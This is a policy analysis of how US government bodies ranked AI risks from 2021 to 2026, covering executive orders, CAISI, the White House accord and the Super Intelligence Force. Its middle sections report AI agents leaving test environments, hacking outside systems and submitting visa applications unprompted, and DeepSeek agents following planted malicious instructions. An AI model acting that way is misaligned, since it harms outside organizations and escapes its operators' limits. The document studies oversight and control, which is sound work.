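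The White House also changed what it meant by bias. In the same month, Trump ordered agencies not to use models with "ideological biases or social agendas", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He meant political slant, whereas the Civil Rights Commission had been concerned about unequal error rates. An agency could therefore obey his order and keep using a border gate that wrongly rejects dark-skinned travelers more often than others, though the budget office's testing rules would still apply.

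Competition therefore ranks first in the plan by a wide margin, followed by misuse and then accidents. The plan gives little weight to loss of control or rights harm.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Action Plan gave much of the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the former AI Safety Institute. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name in June 2025, he complained that the government had used regulation and censorship "under the guise of national security". The center stayed inside NIST, and it still had no power to make rules and tested models by agreement with their developers.

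Lutnick told the center to focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also gave it two tasks that reflected competition with other countries. It had to examine foreign AI systems for backdoors and government influence, and oppose foreign regulation that would burden American companies.

An early CAISI evaluation shows how safety and competition could mix. In September 2025 the center published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The finding is useful to anyone who runs such an agent, but CAISI chose to evaluate DeepSeek's models because they were Chinese.

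In the spring of 2026 CAISI also announced agreements to test American models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. The institute had already signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

The administration had not softened its position in diplomacy. In February 2026 Kratsios led the American delegation to an AI summit in India and spoke about "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The delegation included Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state who had earlier argued for a race to AGI as a member of the US-China commission.

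### Executive Order 14409

Fear of AI-powered hacking rose sharply that spring. *Superintelligence* reported that England's National Health Service was locking down hundreds of its public code repositories, citing Anthropic's Mythos model as a reason. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

Most of the order is about defending computers. Trump gave the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to prioritize defending government systems, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline as July 2. He told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities would get help obtaining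 AI security tools, in some cases including the most capable models. Like the National Security Commission in 2021, he responded to the threat of AI-enabled attacks by calling for more use of AI in defense.

The part about the models themselves works in three steps:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out or support cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a threshold and decides which models are above it. The order calls these "covered frontier models".
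3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

The third step is voluntary. Trump also ruled out reading this part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing, which is what Gladstone AI had recommended to the State Department in 2024. (A separate June directive covers the AI that national security agencies use themselves.)

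Earlier drafts had set 90 days of access instead of 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump had planned to sign a draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Pompilio noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) that the signed text was nearly identical to a draft leaked on May 22, so the dispute may have changed little except the time limit. Defense One described the signed version as friendlier to business (*Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026).

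A month is probably enough to run tests that officials have already prepared, but it leaves much less time to observe how an agent behaves over long tasks, or for a developer to fix what the testers find and have them check again. Three months, though, is a long delay for a company whose competitors release new models several times a year, and a developer can refuse a voluntary request it finds too burdensome. BGR, a lobbying firm, considered the voluntary framework "a workable starting point". Trump's decision to shorten testing rather than delay releases still fits the pattern of the administration's other decisions.

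The order also treats the danger as a human attacker with a powerful tool. The classified tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would fall below the threshold. They measure what a model can do, and it would take a different kind of test to find out what it will do when nobody has asked it to attack anything. In the section on crime, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, which does little about an AI that breaks in on its own.

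Leadership of the work on frontier models also moved to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through the director of NIST, and the order does not name CAISI.

A coalition of advocates wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the voluntary framework, which was still confidential. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argued that the review process "must be public". The government has good reason to classify the test questions, because attackers could learn from them what works and developers could train their models to pass. Those risks do not apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a leading model is valuable, and without published rules outsiders cannot tell whether a company got it for security or political reasons.

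### Agents that broke into outside systems

During the summer of 2026, American companies began to disclose break-ins carried out by AI models without a human attacker. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

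In a test of this kind, the developer measures how capable an agent is by telling it to break into a practice target on a closed network. Anthropic said it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The models found signs that their targets were real, gave those signs too little weight and carried on with the task. Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned and reckless, but found no attempt by the models to hide it.

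These incidents are best classed as accidents rather than misuse, though they looked like cyberattacks to the victims. The companies could still stop the models, and in Anthropic's cases a human error made the incidents possible. They come closer to loss of control than the laboratory findings of earlier years, because the models ignored a limit their operators cared about and affected real outsiders. An agent that did the same and also hid its actions would be much harder to stop.

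The National AI Advisory Committee and the House task force argued in 2024 for concentrating on demonstrable harms. Nothing catastrophic happened in 2026, but by then agents had demonstrably acted outside their limits, which weakens that argument.

According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on September 29 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

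### The September accord

On the same day, Trump had the leaders of the industry at the White House. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Basu describes as Washington's response to "the most alarming run" of AI safety failures so far. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
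2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the repairs happen.

The first layer goes further than the June order. It includes alignment, and its clause on hacking covers what a model does without an attacker's help. That clause matches the summer's disclosures so closely that they very likely prompted it. In Mascellino's summary, none of the layers concerns discrimination or surveillance.

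The accord is not law, and the companies face no penalty if they break their promises, though it leaves room for later laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has argued for slowing frontier development, signed it but called it only "a start". Sacks wrote that, thanks to Trump's leadership, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

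### The superintelligence order

Trump also signed an order that day to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the executive branch's documents and websites. In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), he justified the change by saying that modern systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when the older term came into use (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). He later added that the technology is "not artificial, it's super".

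Trump's order gives "super intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. This definition covers programs that recommend films, which is not what researchers mean by the word. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until the end of November, to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

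The change makes it harder to rank risks. An official who wants to warn the president about machines that outthink every expert no longer has a separate word for them, and a report on the dangers of "super intelligence" might be about those machines or about software that sorts benefit claims. Agencies also apply the change unevenly. Giella found a State Department page that introduces a program as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, who had co-chaired the House task force, said Congress would use "SI" only for a model that is close to actual superintelligence.

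CAISI got another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that it must complete a report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks are also members.

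The choice of leaders is a clue to the task force's priorities, because two of the four come from intelligence and defense and none from a civil rights office. Another clue is its purpose, which still included competition. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, describes that purpose in *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) as ensuring American leadership in the global AI race and protecting the public's interests.

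The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter, which started the 120-day period, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The period therefore ends on February 12, 2027. Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord.

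That week the four leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. So the officials were worried about what models do unprompted, as well as about who might steal or abuse them.

It is less clear what they could do to a company that ignored the warning. The task force has no authority from Congress, as Stan points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), and by a White House account its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. But its members have powers of their own. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it might argue that a company deceived them by publicly signing the accord and then skipping the audits.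 The Pentagon has leverage as a large customer. These are indirect ways to enforce a promise, and they depend on officials wanting to use them.

### What the science council has to assess

The most informative document for ranking risks is the task force's request to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outside experts who advise the president. PCAST was the obvious outside group to ask because the National AI Advisory Committee was largely inactive. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), PCAST has to evaluate AI risk in three areas.

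| Area in the request | Nearest risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection | Misuse, accidents | An attacker uses a model to break into a water plant, or the plant's own AI adds too much chlorine |
| Biosecurity and dual-use applications | Misuse | A model that designs medicines helps someone alter a pathogen |
| Model control and accountability | Loss of control, accidents | An agent leaves its test environment, and its developer tells no one for weeks |
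| None | Rights harm | A face search makes an innocent person a suspect |

"Dual-use" describes technology that has both peaceful and harmful applications.

The third area, control of the models, is new, and the White House put it on the same level as the other two, cyberattacks and biological weapons. The National Security Commission, the senators and the House task force had all given loss of control little or no space, and Gladstone's warning about it had little visible effect in 2024.

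But PCAST could interpret the wording in several ways. "Model control" could mean whether people can stop an agent that resists them, or it could mean who holds a model's weights, a question about theft. "Accountability" could lead to a study of corporate reporting lines. The visa case and the accord's clause on hacking both favor the first reading of "model control", but a council that preferred a safer topic could answer the request with a report on audits and access controls. The most important recommendation to look for in the report is testing whether models accept shutdown and correction.

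Harm to people's rights has no area of its own. PCAST could include some of it under accountability, for example by asking who is responsible for an automated decision that harms someone, but none of the three headings requires this. The White House seems to have left rights out because it regarded AI risk as a matter of security, as its choice of an intelligence chief to run the task force also suggests. Existing rules are a less convincing explanation. Discrimination is already illegal, and the budget office already has rules for agencies' use of AI, but hacking and making biological weapons are also illegal, and both still got an area.

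Two of the task force's three headings cover misuse, which puts it first by this measure, and the third covers both loss of control and accidents. The list does not mention competition, but the task force exists partly to keep the United States ahead. The largest change from the Action Plan is that loss of control has moved up, while the place of rights harm has not changed.

### The council in 2024 and in 2026

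PCAST had already written about AI in April 2024, when it gave President Biden *Supercharging Research*, a report on how AI could speed up science. The mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Laura Greene led the work. The council wanted the government to share computing power and data more widely with researchers, support basic research on AI and help scientists build AI into their work. It discussed risk mainly in one of its five recommendations, where it called for responsible and transparent use of AI at every stage of research and warned that AI could produce results that are wrong, biased or impossible to repeat.

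These are accidents, and they may also harm people's rights where the results are biased against some groups. The report was not about misuse by adversaries or systems that escape control, mostly because of what it was assigned to study. Still, PCAST has to start almost from the beginning on the 2026 request.

The council's membership has changed more than its subject. Most of Biden's members were university scientists, but some came from industry, including Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, who had served on the National Security Commission. Trump named his first members in March 2026, and most were technology executives and investors, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, the investor Marc Andreessen, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle. Catz had also served on that commission. Su returned, and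 the physicist John Martinis was one of the few researchers. Kratsios and Sacks co-chair the council.

Executives know things about frontier models that few professors can find out, including how often the controls fail. But Zuckerberg and Huang, who both signed the accord, would be assessing whether companies like their own can control their models and how far the government should hold them accountable. Meta disclosed one of the summer's incidents. Sacks, who reportedly had concerns about the June order before Trump rejected the first version, would oversee the work. Members could abstain from parts of the report, as two members of the National Security Commission did in 2021, but so many on this council have a stake in the answer that abstentions might leave few people to write it. The law requires a committee to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view, which is hard to reconcile with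 a council that has so many suppliers and so few independent critics.

It is unclear whether PCAST had finished its assessment by early December 2026. The task force's deadline was still more than two months away. If PCAST publishes the report, the Federal Advisory Committee Act gives the president a year to tell Congress what, if anything, he will do about it, so the request could eventually produce an official answer on loss of control.

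### The testing center and the White House

PCAST will need evidence, and much of what the civilian government knows about frontier models comes from the testing center now called CAISSI. On November 8 the Associated Press, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office. The report, which PBS News carried as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), also said the arrangement had raised concerns about the center's independence.

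The White House has an ordinary reason to want this information, since a president should not have to wait for a memo to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department to learn that a model is dangerous. But a political office that sees results early could also press for a softer conclusion about a friend or a harsher one about an opponent. The center tests models from companies that the president praises or attacks in public, and its results can affect a release worth billions of dollars. An informal arrangement makes such pressure harder to detect because it may leave no written record. The report is not evidence that anyone has altered a result. Still, a test is useful to outsiders only if they believe it, and developers, who all take part voluntarily, may stop giving the center access if they distrust it.

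### Self-policing and its critics

Vice President JD Vance defended the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). In the June order, Trump similarly attributed America's lead partly to a refusal to "stifle" innovation with burdensome rules. He had also signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. A practical argument for working with the companies is that they agreed to the accord within weeks of the disclosures, while a law could have taken Congress years. The methods for controlling models are also changing too fast to write into a statute.

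In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. For example, an AI company that follows the accord can choose its outside auditor and may also decide which systems the auditor sees and what counts as passing. Financial auditors, by contrast, work to a common standard under a regulator that can punish them. Under the accord, a careful company and a careless one could both announce that they had passed an independent audit.

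*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization to write safety and security standards. This could answer part of Wheeler's objection, because all members would share the same standards. Clayton knows the model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, since the commission oversees such an organization for American stockbrokers. That organization works under a federal statute, and the commission approves its rules and can overrule its decisions. An AI version would have no regulator overseeing it unless Congress created one. Nguyen thinks self-regulation can be effective but also needs the government's involvement.

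The Justice Department has since given the accord some indirect weight. In November it formed its own task force on AI crime, which is also its main link to the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate the compliance programs of companies that develop or use AI. The nine-page memo cites the accord on the need for strong internal controls and for finding and fixing problems quickly, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). Ignoring the accord still breaks no law, but if prosecutors are already investigating a company for something else, its lack of controls could count against it.

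The department also stressed that it would not be a "general regulator" of AI. Its guidance matters only where there may be a crime, and most crimes require a person who intended or at least knowingly risked the harm. A developer whose agent breaks into a hospital's network during a badly configured test may have committed no crime. Smalley notes that the administration's hands-off approach had by then caused a backlash among the public and some Republican lawmakers.

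## Did rivalry cause the differences in ranking?

From 2021 to 2026, these bodies ranked the four risks very differently. In the table, a risk is "high" if a document put it near the top, "middle" if it got its own recommendations, "low" if it got passing attention, and "absent" if it got none.

| Body and date | Framing | Misuse | Accidents | Loss of control | Rights harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
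| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Competition | High | Middle | Low | Middle |
| White House science office (OSTP), 2022 | Rights | Low | Middle | Absent | High |
| National AI Advisory Committee, 2023–24 | Mostly rights | Middle | Middle | Low | High |
| Gladstone AI, March 2024 | Safety | High | Middle | High | Absent |
| Senate working group, May 2024 | Competition | High | Low | Low | Middle |
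| Commission on Civil Rights, September 2024 | Rights | Absent | Middle | Absent | High |
| Homeland Security board, November 2024 | Safety | High | Middle | Low | Low |
| US-China commission, November 2024 | Competition | Middle | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| House task force, December 2024 | Competition | Middle | Low | Absent | Middle |
| National AI Advisory Committee, January 2025 | Competition, in wording | Middle | Middle | Absent | Low |
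| White House Action Plan, July 2025 | Competition | High | Middle | Low | Low |
| Super Intelligence Force's request, October 2026 | Safety, with competition | High | Middle | High | Absent |
| US-China commission, November 2026 | Competition | High | Absent | Absent | Middle |

Readers could argue about neighboring grades, but few would turn a "high" into an "absent".

Seven of the 13 entries use the competition framing. None of the seven gives rights harm a high priority, and all of them rank misuse in the middle or higher. This suggests that rivalry with China lowers the priority of rights harm and raises that of misuse, but the evidence is partly circular because the framing and the grades both come from reading the same text. A document that discusses rights at length gets both the rights label and a high grade for rights harm.

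Rivalry with China does not easily explain why loss of control ranks low. Eleven entries give it a low priority or none, including all three that put rights first, and rivalry played little part in those three. Their authors more likely ignored loss of control because nobody had asked them about it and because, at least in 2022, no AI system seemed able to resist its operators.

Other cases don't fit this explanation either. Gladstone wrote for a national security office but blamed a race among American companies. The National AI Advisory Committee dropped most of its civil rights advice in a draft that never named China. The US-China commission, the body most concerned with China, eventually proposed a consent rule for data brokers, similar to what the civil rights bodies might have proposed. The Super Intelligence Force exists partly to keep the United States ahead, yet it asked for advice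 on controlling AI models as well as on cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that fear of losing to China lowers attention to safety. If it did, attention should have dropped in 2026, when China was catching up. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reports a Commerce Department finding that a leading Chinese model was only about eight months behind the American frontier. By July the Chinese model Kimi was "just about as good" as American technology, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). But that same month, Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both obtained the government's approval before releasing their latest models widely, which would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

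### Mandates and members

If a body's mandate determines its ranking, it should put first whatever Congress or the president told it to study, and keep doing so until the mandate changes. The first part of this prediction fits well, since the Commission on Civil Rights studied discrimination and a nonproliferation office paid for a report about weapons. The second part fits less well, because the US-China commission shifted its focus from an AGI race to permits and consent forms while its mandate stayed the same.

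The mandate is also hard to separate from rivalry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its national AI plan. A year later Congress created the National Security Commission and told it to "advance" AI. Rivalry may therefore have shaped that commission's ranking before it had any members, since lawmakers worried about China could write their concerns into the statute rather than persuade the commissioners.

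Two cases count against the idea that members' backgrounds caused the differences. If backgrounds decided the rankings, the two bodies Eric Schmidt chaired should have ranked risks the same way, but one wrote the Pentagon's ethical principles and the other put competition first. Bodies full of executives should also have gone easy on rules, but the Homeland Security board, which had several of the industry's most powerful executives, recommended testing for bias.

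Company ties do not all favor the same policy, either. Transformer reports that NVIDIA called chip export controls "misguided" while Anthropic's chief executive wanted tighter ones, and that both companies argued their policy would help America win. A background in AI safety also does not reliably lead to the safety framing. Jason Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford before he worked at the National Security Commission, and the article names him as one of the people behind the 2022 controls on chip exports to China. Someone who fears catastrophe can support a competition policy because they believe the other side would be more careless.

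### Presidents and events

If the change of president explains the differences in ranking, the rankings should shift sharply in January 2025 and move little within a term. The advisory committee's draft for Trump fits this pattern well. The White House's own documents do not, because loss of control rose from a low to a high ranking between July 2025 and October 2026 under one president, with David Sacks and Michael Kratsios advising him throughout.

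New capabilities and incidents explain that second change better. On this account, attention follows what AI systems have visibly done, whoever is in office. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traces the June order to worries about the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that the newest models "spooked" officials across the government. Break-ins by AI agents followed in the summer, and a White House accord in September included a clause about models that hack on their own.

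Not everyone saw a real change at first. Axios' *Behind Washington's AI safety pivot* (2026) quotes Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, describing the administration's statements as mostly "an internal debate" about reconciling its dislike of regulation with AI progress. He was speaking in May, before the order, the break-ins and the accord. He was partly right, because the commitments that followed were voluntary.

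Schmidt's later writing also suggests that the differences came more from changes in AI capabilities than from changing views of China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a 2025 warning by Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang that officials in a race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. The commission Schmidt had chaired four years earlier hardly mentioned this danger. Schmidt and Wang still worried about China in 2025, and that January Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

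But incidents do not explain where risks to rights ranked. Wrongful arrests after face recognition errors were well documented by 2026, yet the Super Intelligence Force still left them out of its request. An incident seems to raise a risk's rank only when the officials in charge already consider it their job to address that kind of harm.

### Lobbying and the postponed order

If industry lobbying drives the rankings, advice should be weakest where rules would cost companies most, and warnings about China should multiply when a rule is close to passing. Good evidence supports the second prediction. In 2024, when California was considering Senate Bill 1047, which would have required safety tests for powerful models, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer also retells a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman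 told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The postponement of Trump's AI order on May 21, 2026 shows how hard it is to separate the effects of lobbying from those of rivalry. Trump said he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) instead attributes the postponement to technology figures who had lobbied him not to sign. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gives another possible reason, that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

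All three accounts could be true. A lobbyist who wants to stop a testing rule will choose the argument the president finds most convincing, and the president may sincerely believe it. In that case, rivalry is a real cause of the decision, but it had an effect that day because someone with a commercial interest brought it up. Trump signed a version with a shorter testing period 12 days later.

The first part of the prediction is weaker. Regulating the government's own use of face recognition costs AI developers little, but advice on it disappeared in 2025 anyway. The advisory committee stopped asking for civil rights lawyers at the Justice Department, and it didn't take lobbying by companies to bring that about.

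### One body at two dates

The best available test is to compare each body's advice over time, because much about the body stays the same. The advisory committee kept its statute, its chair and most of its members when the president changed, but its advice on rights nearly disappeared. The White House kept its president and its main AI advisers while AI agents broke into outside systems, and loss of control moved up its ranking of risks. The US-China commission kept its mandate but lost a third of its members between its 2024 and 2025 reports, while Chinese models spread through American companies. It went from proposing a race in 2024 to proposing rules for Chinese products in 2026.

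The first comparison points to the president as the main cause, the second to incidents, and the third to rivalry, though in a new form. None of them isolates its cause completely. For instance, DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration, so a new president and a shock from China arrived together. But the advisory committee already had a draft for the new administration on its agenda in December, so it had begun adapting to Trump before R1 came out.

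The six case histories still cannot show whether rivalry caused the differences in ranking. Rivalry and the five alternatives make six possible causes for six cases, and the cases influenced one another. Yll Bajraktari ran the National Security Commission's staff and then joined the advisory committee. The senators copied the commission's figure of $32 billion. Jacob Helberg went from the US-China commission to the State Department. Most important, all these documents were written after 2017, so nobody can observe how an American commission would have ranked the risks without a Chinese rival.

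### How three governments write about safety

Comparing countries is another way to test whether rivalry caused the differences. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) examines how American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025 present AI as a security issue. It draws on securitization theory, which holds that an issue becomes a security issue when officials successfully present it as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. The sample includes laws, executive orders and strategy documents, such as the EU's AI Act, Biden's 2023 order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

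The method maps which words occur near each other. A computer slides a 15-word window along the text and counts the windows that contain each term and each pair of terms. It then scores each pair by normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ [−log₂ P(x, y)]

Here P(x) and P(y) are the shares of windows that contain each term, and P(x, y) is the share that contains both. A score of 1 means the two terms always occur together, 0 means they occur together as often as chance would predict, and a negative score means they do so less often. Guo and Zhang dropped pairs with negative scores and linked the rest in a network. They also measured which terms had the most links (degree centrality) and which were linked to other well-connected terms (eigenvector centrality).

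| Measure | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | Risk (0.388) | High-risk (0.367) | Safety/security (0.286) |
| Term best linked to other central terms | Education (0.437) | Conformity assessment (0.455) | Generated content (0.484) |
| Term closest to "safety", by NPMI | Robustness (0.383) | Health (0.517) | Stability (0.242) |

They concluded that the three governments mean different things by "safety": American officials treat it as an engineering property of a system, the EU as a legal condition for selling a product, and China as social order. They argue that rivalry alone cannot explain why the rules differ, because existing institutions respond to the same alarm by regulating what they already know how to regulate. This resembles the mandate explanation on a larger scale.

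However, the American result is based on very little text. In the study's tables, "employment" has 16 mentions and appears in 240 windows, or 15 per mention. "Robustness" and "reliability", the second-closest term, each appear in 15 windows, so each seems to occur once in the American sample. The link between safety and engineering may come from a single sentence. The European link between safety and health has much more support, with 715 shared windows.

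Guo and Zhang also name only some of the documents they used. The most frequent American term they list is "automated system", the phrase OSTP used for the systems its AI Bill of Rights covers, so documents about rights may be heavily represented. Neither "China" nor "competition" is among the 49 American terms listed. Rivalry may hardly appear in these texts, or the method may have left such words out. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what agencies do.

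These results make it more plausible that institutions matter, but they do not show that rivalry matters little, because two governments can compete fiercely for the same chips and customers while meaning different things by "safety".

### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a legal paper, gives rivalry a much larger role. It coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues that this belief makes sense only if a lead would last, rules slow innovation substantially, and moving faster makes the country safer overall. He rejects all three conditions. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. If both countries follow the Regulation Sacrifice view, both lose their safeguards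 and neither gets a lasting advantage.

His evidence that companies spread this belief comes largely from their letters to the government about the 2025 Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state AI rules could hurt competitiveness and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the government instead. It also used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright limits on training data. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's letter. Google described a "global AI competition" and asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

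These letters show that companies found the argument useful. They are weaker evidence that companies gave officials the idea. Trump had made "global AI dominance" the plan's goal before he asked for comments, and companies usually describe what they want from the government in the government's own terms.

The letters also show that a company can use the same rhetoric to argue for more oversight. Anthropic wrote about maintaining American dominance and asked for fewer barriers to deploying AI, but it also wanted federal agencies to have the capacity to assess powerful models quickly for security risks. The Action Plan later included such assessments.

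Abiri finds a similar pattern in China, which dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft of its 2023 rules for generative AI, apparently to help domestic companies. But the final rules required developers to file their algorithms with the government and undergo security assessments, which the US did not require of American developers. Many of these duties serve censorship and are no model for a democracy. Still, the two countries wrote very different rules under the same rivalry, so it leaves governments more choice than its American proponents suggest.

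### Is the race narrative mainly American?

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued that the story of a US-China race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a conclusion that Rendall and colleagues endorse. The claim concerns only a race to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance, and is consistent with the countries competing over AI.

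Much of the evidence comes from Transformer. China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive national AI strategy, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state program to build AGI would require. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

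These sources are closer to one line of research than to three separate confirmations. The *Transformer* article is by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors and draws on their joint paper, which Rendall and colleagues also cite. According to a disclosure in the article, the publication's main funder also funded several of the organizations the article describes. Neither the overlap nor the funding makes the findings wrong.

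*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and describes a belief, which it calls "AI nationalism", that American companies serve the country by building technology that promotes its values. Industry witnesses linked these values to unrestricted development, and several senators then took up the idea. That order may be weak evidence that the witnesses influenced the senators, because witnesses normally testify before senators question them, and Congress had been creating commissions on competition with China since 2000.

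*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars tended to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is useful throughout the economy and is not a specific weapon, but they accepted that an arms race in military AI was possible.

### What Biden's officials said in private

The most direct evidence that rivalry decided everything comes from the Biden administration, which had published the AI Bill of Rights. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China", and summed up their message as "Nothing else matters". The officials also had concerns about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but in private they indicated that they calculated every move and risk to keep China from winning.

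That summary is in the reporters' own words, and they don't name the officials. Journalists who cover power and security probably heard more from national security staff than from the people who wrote about hiring tools. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, sounded less single-minded on the record. He wanted to stay ahead but also manage the "downside risks", and he said Trump should try to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework.

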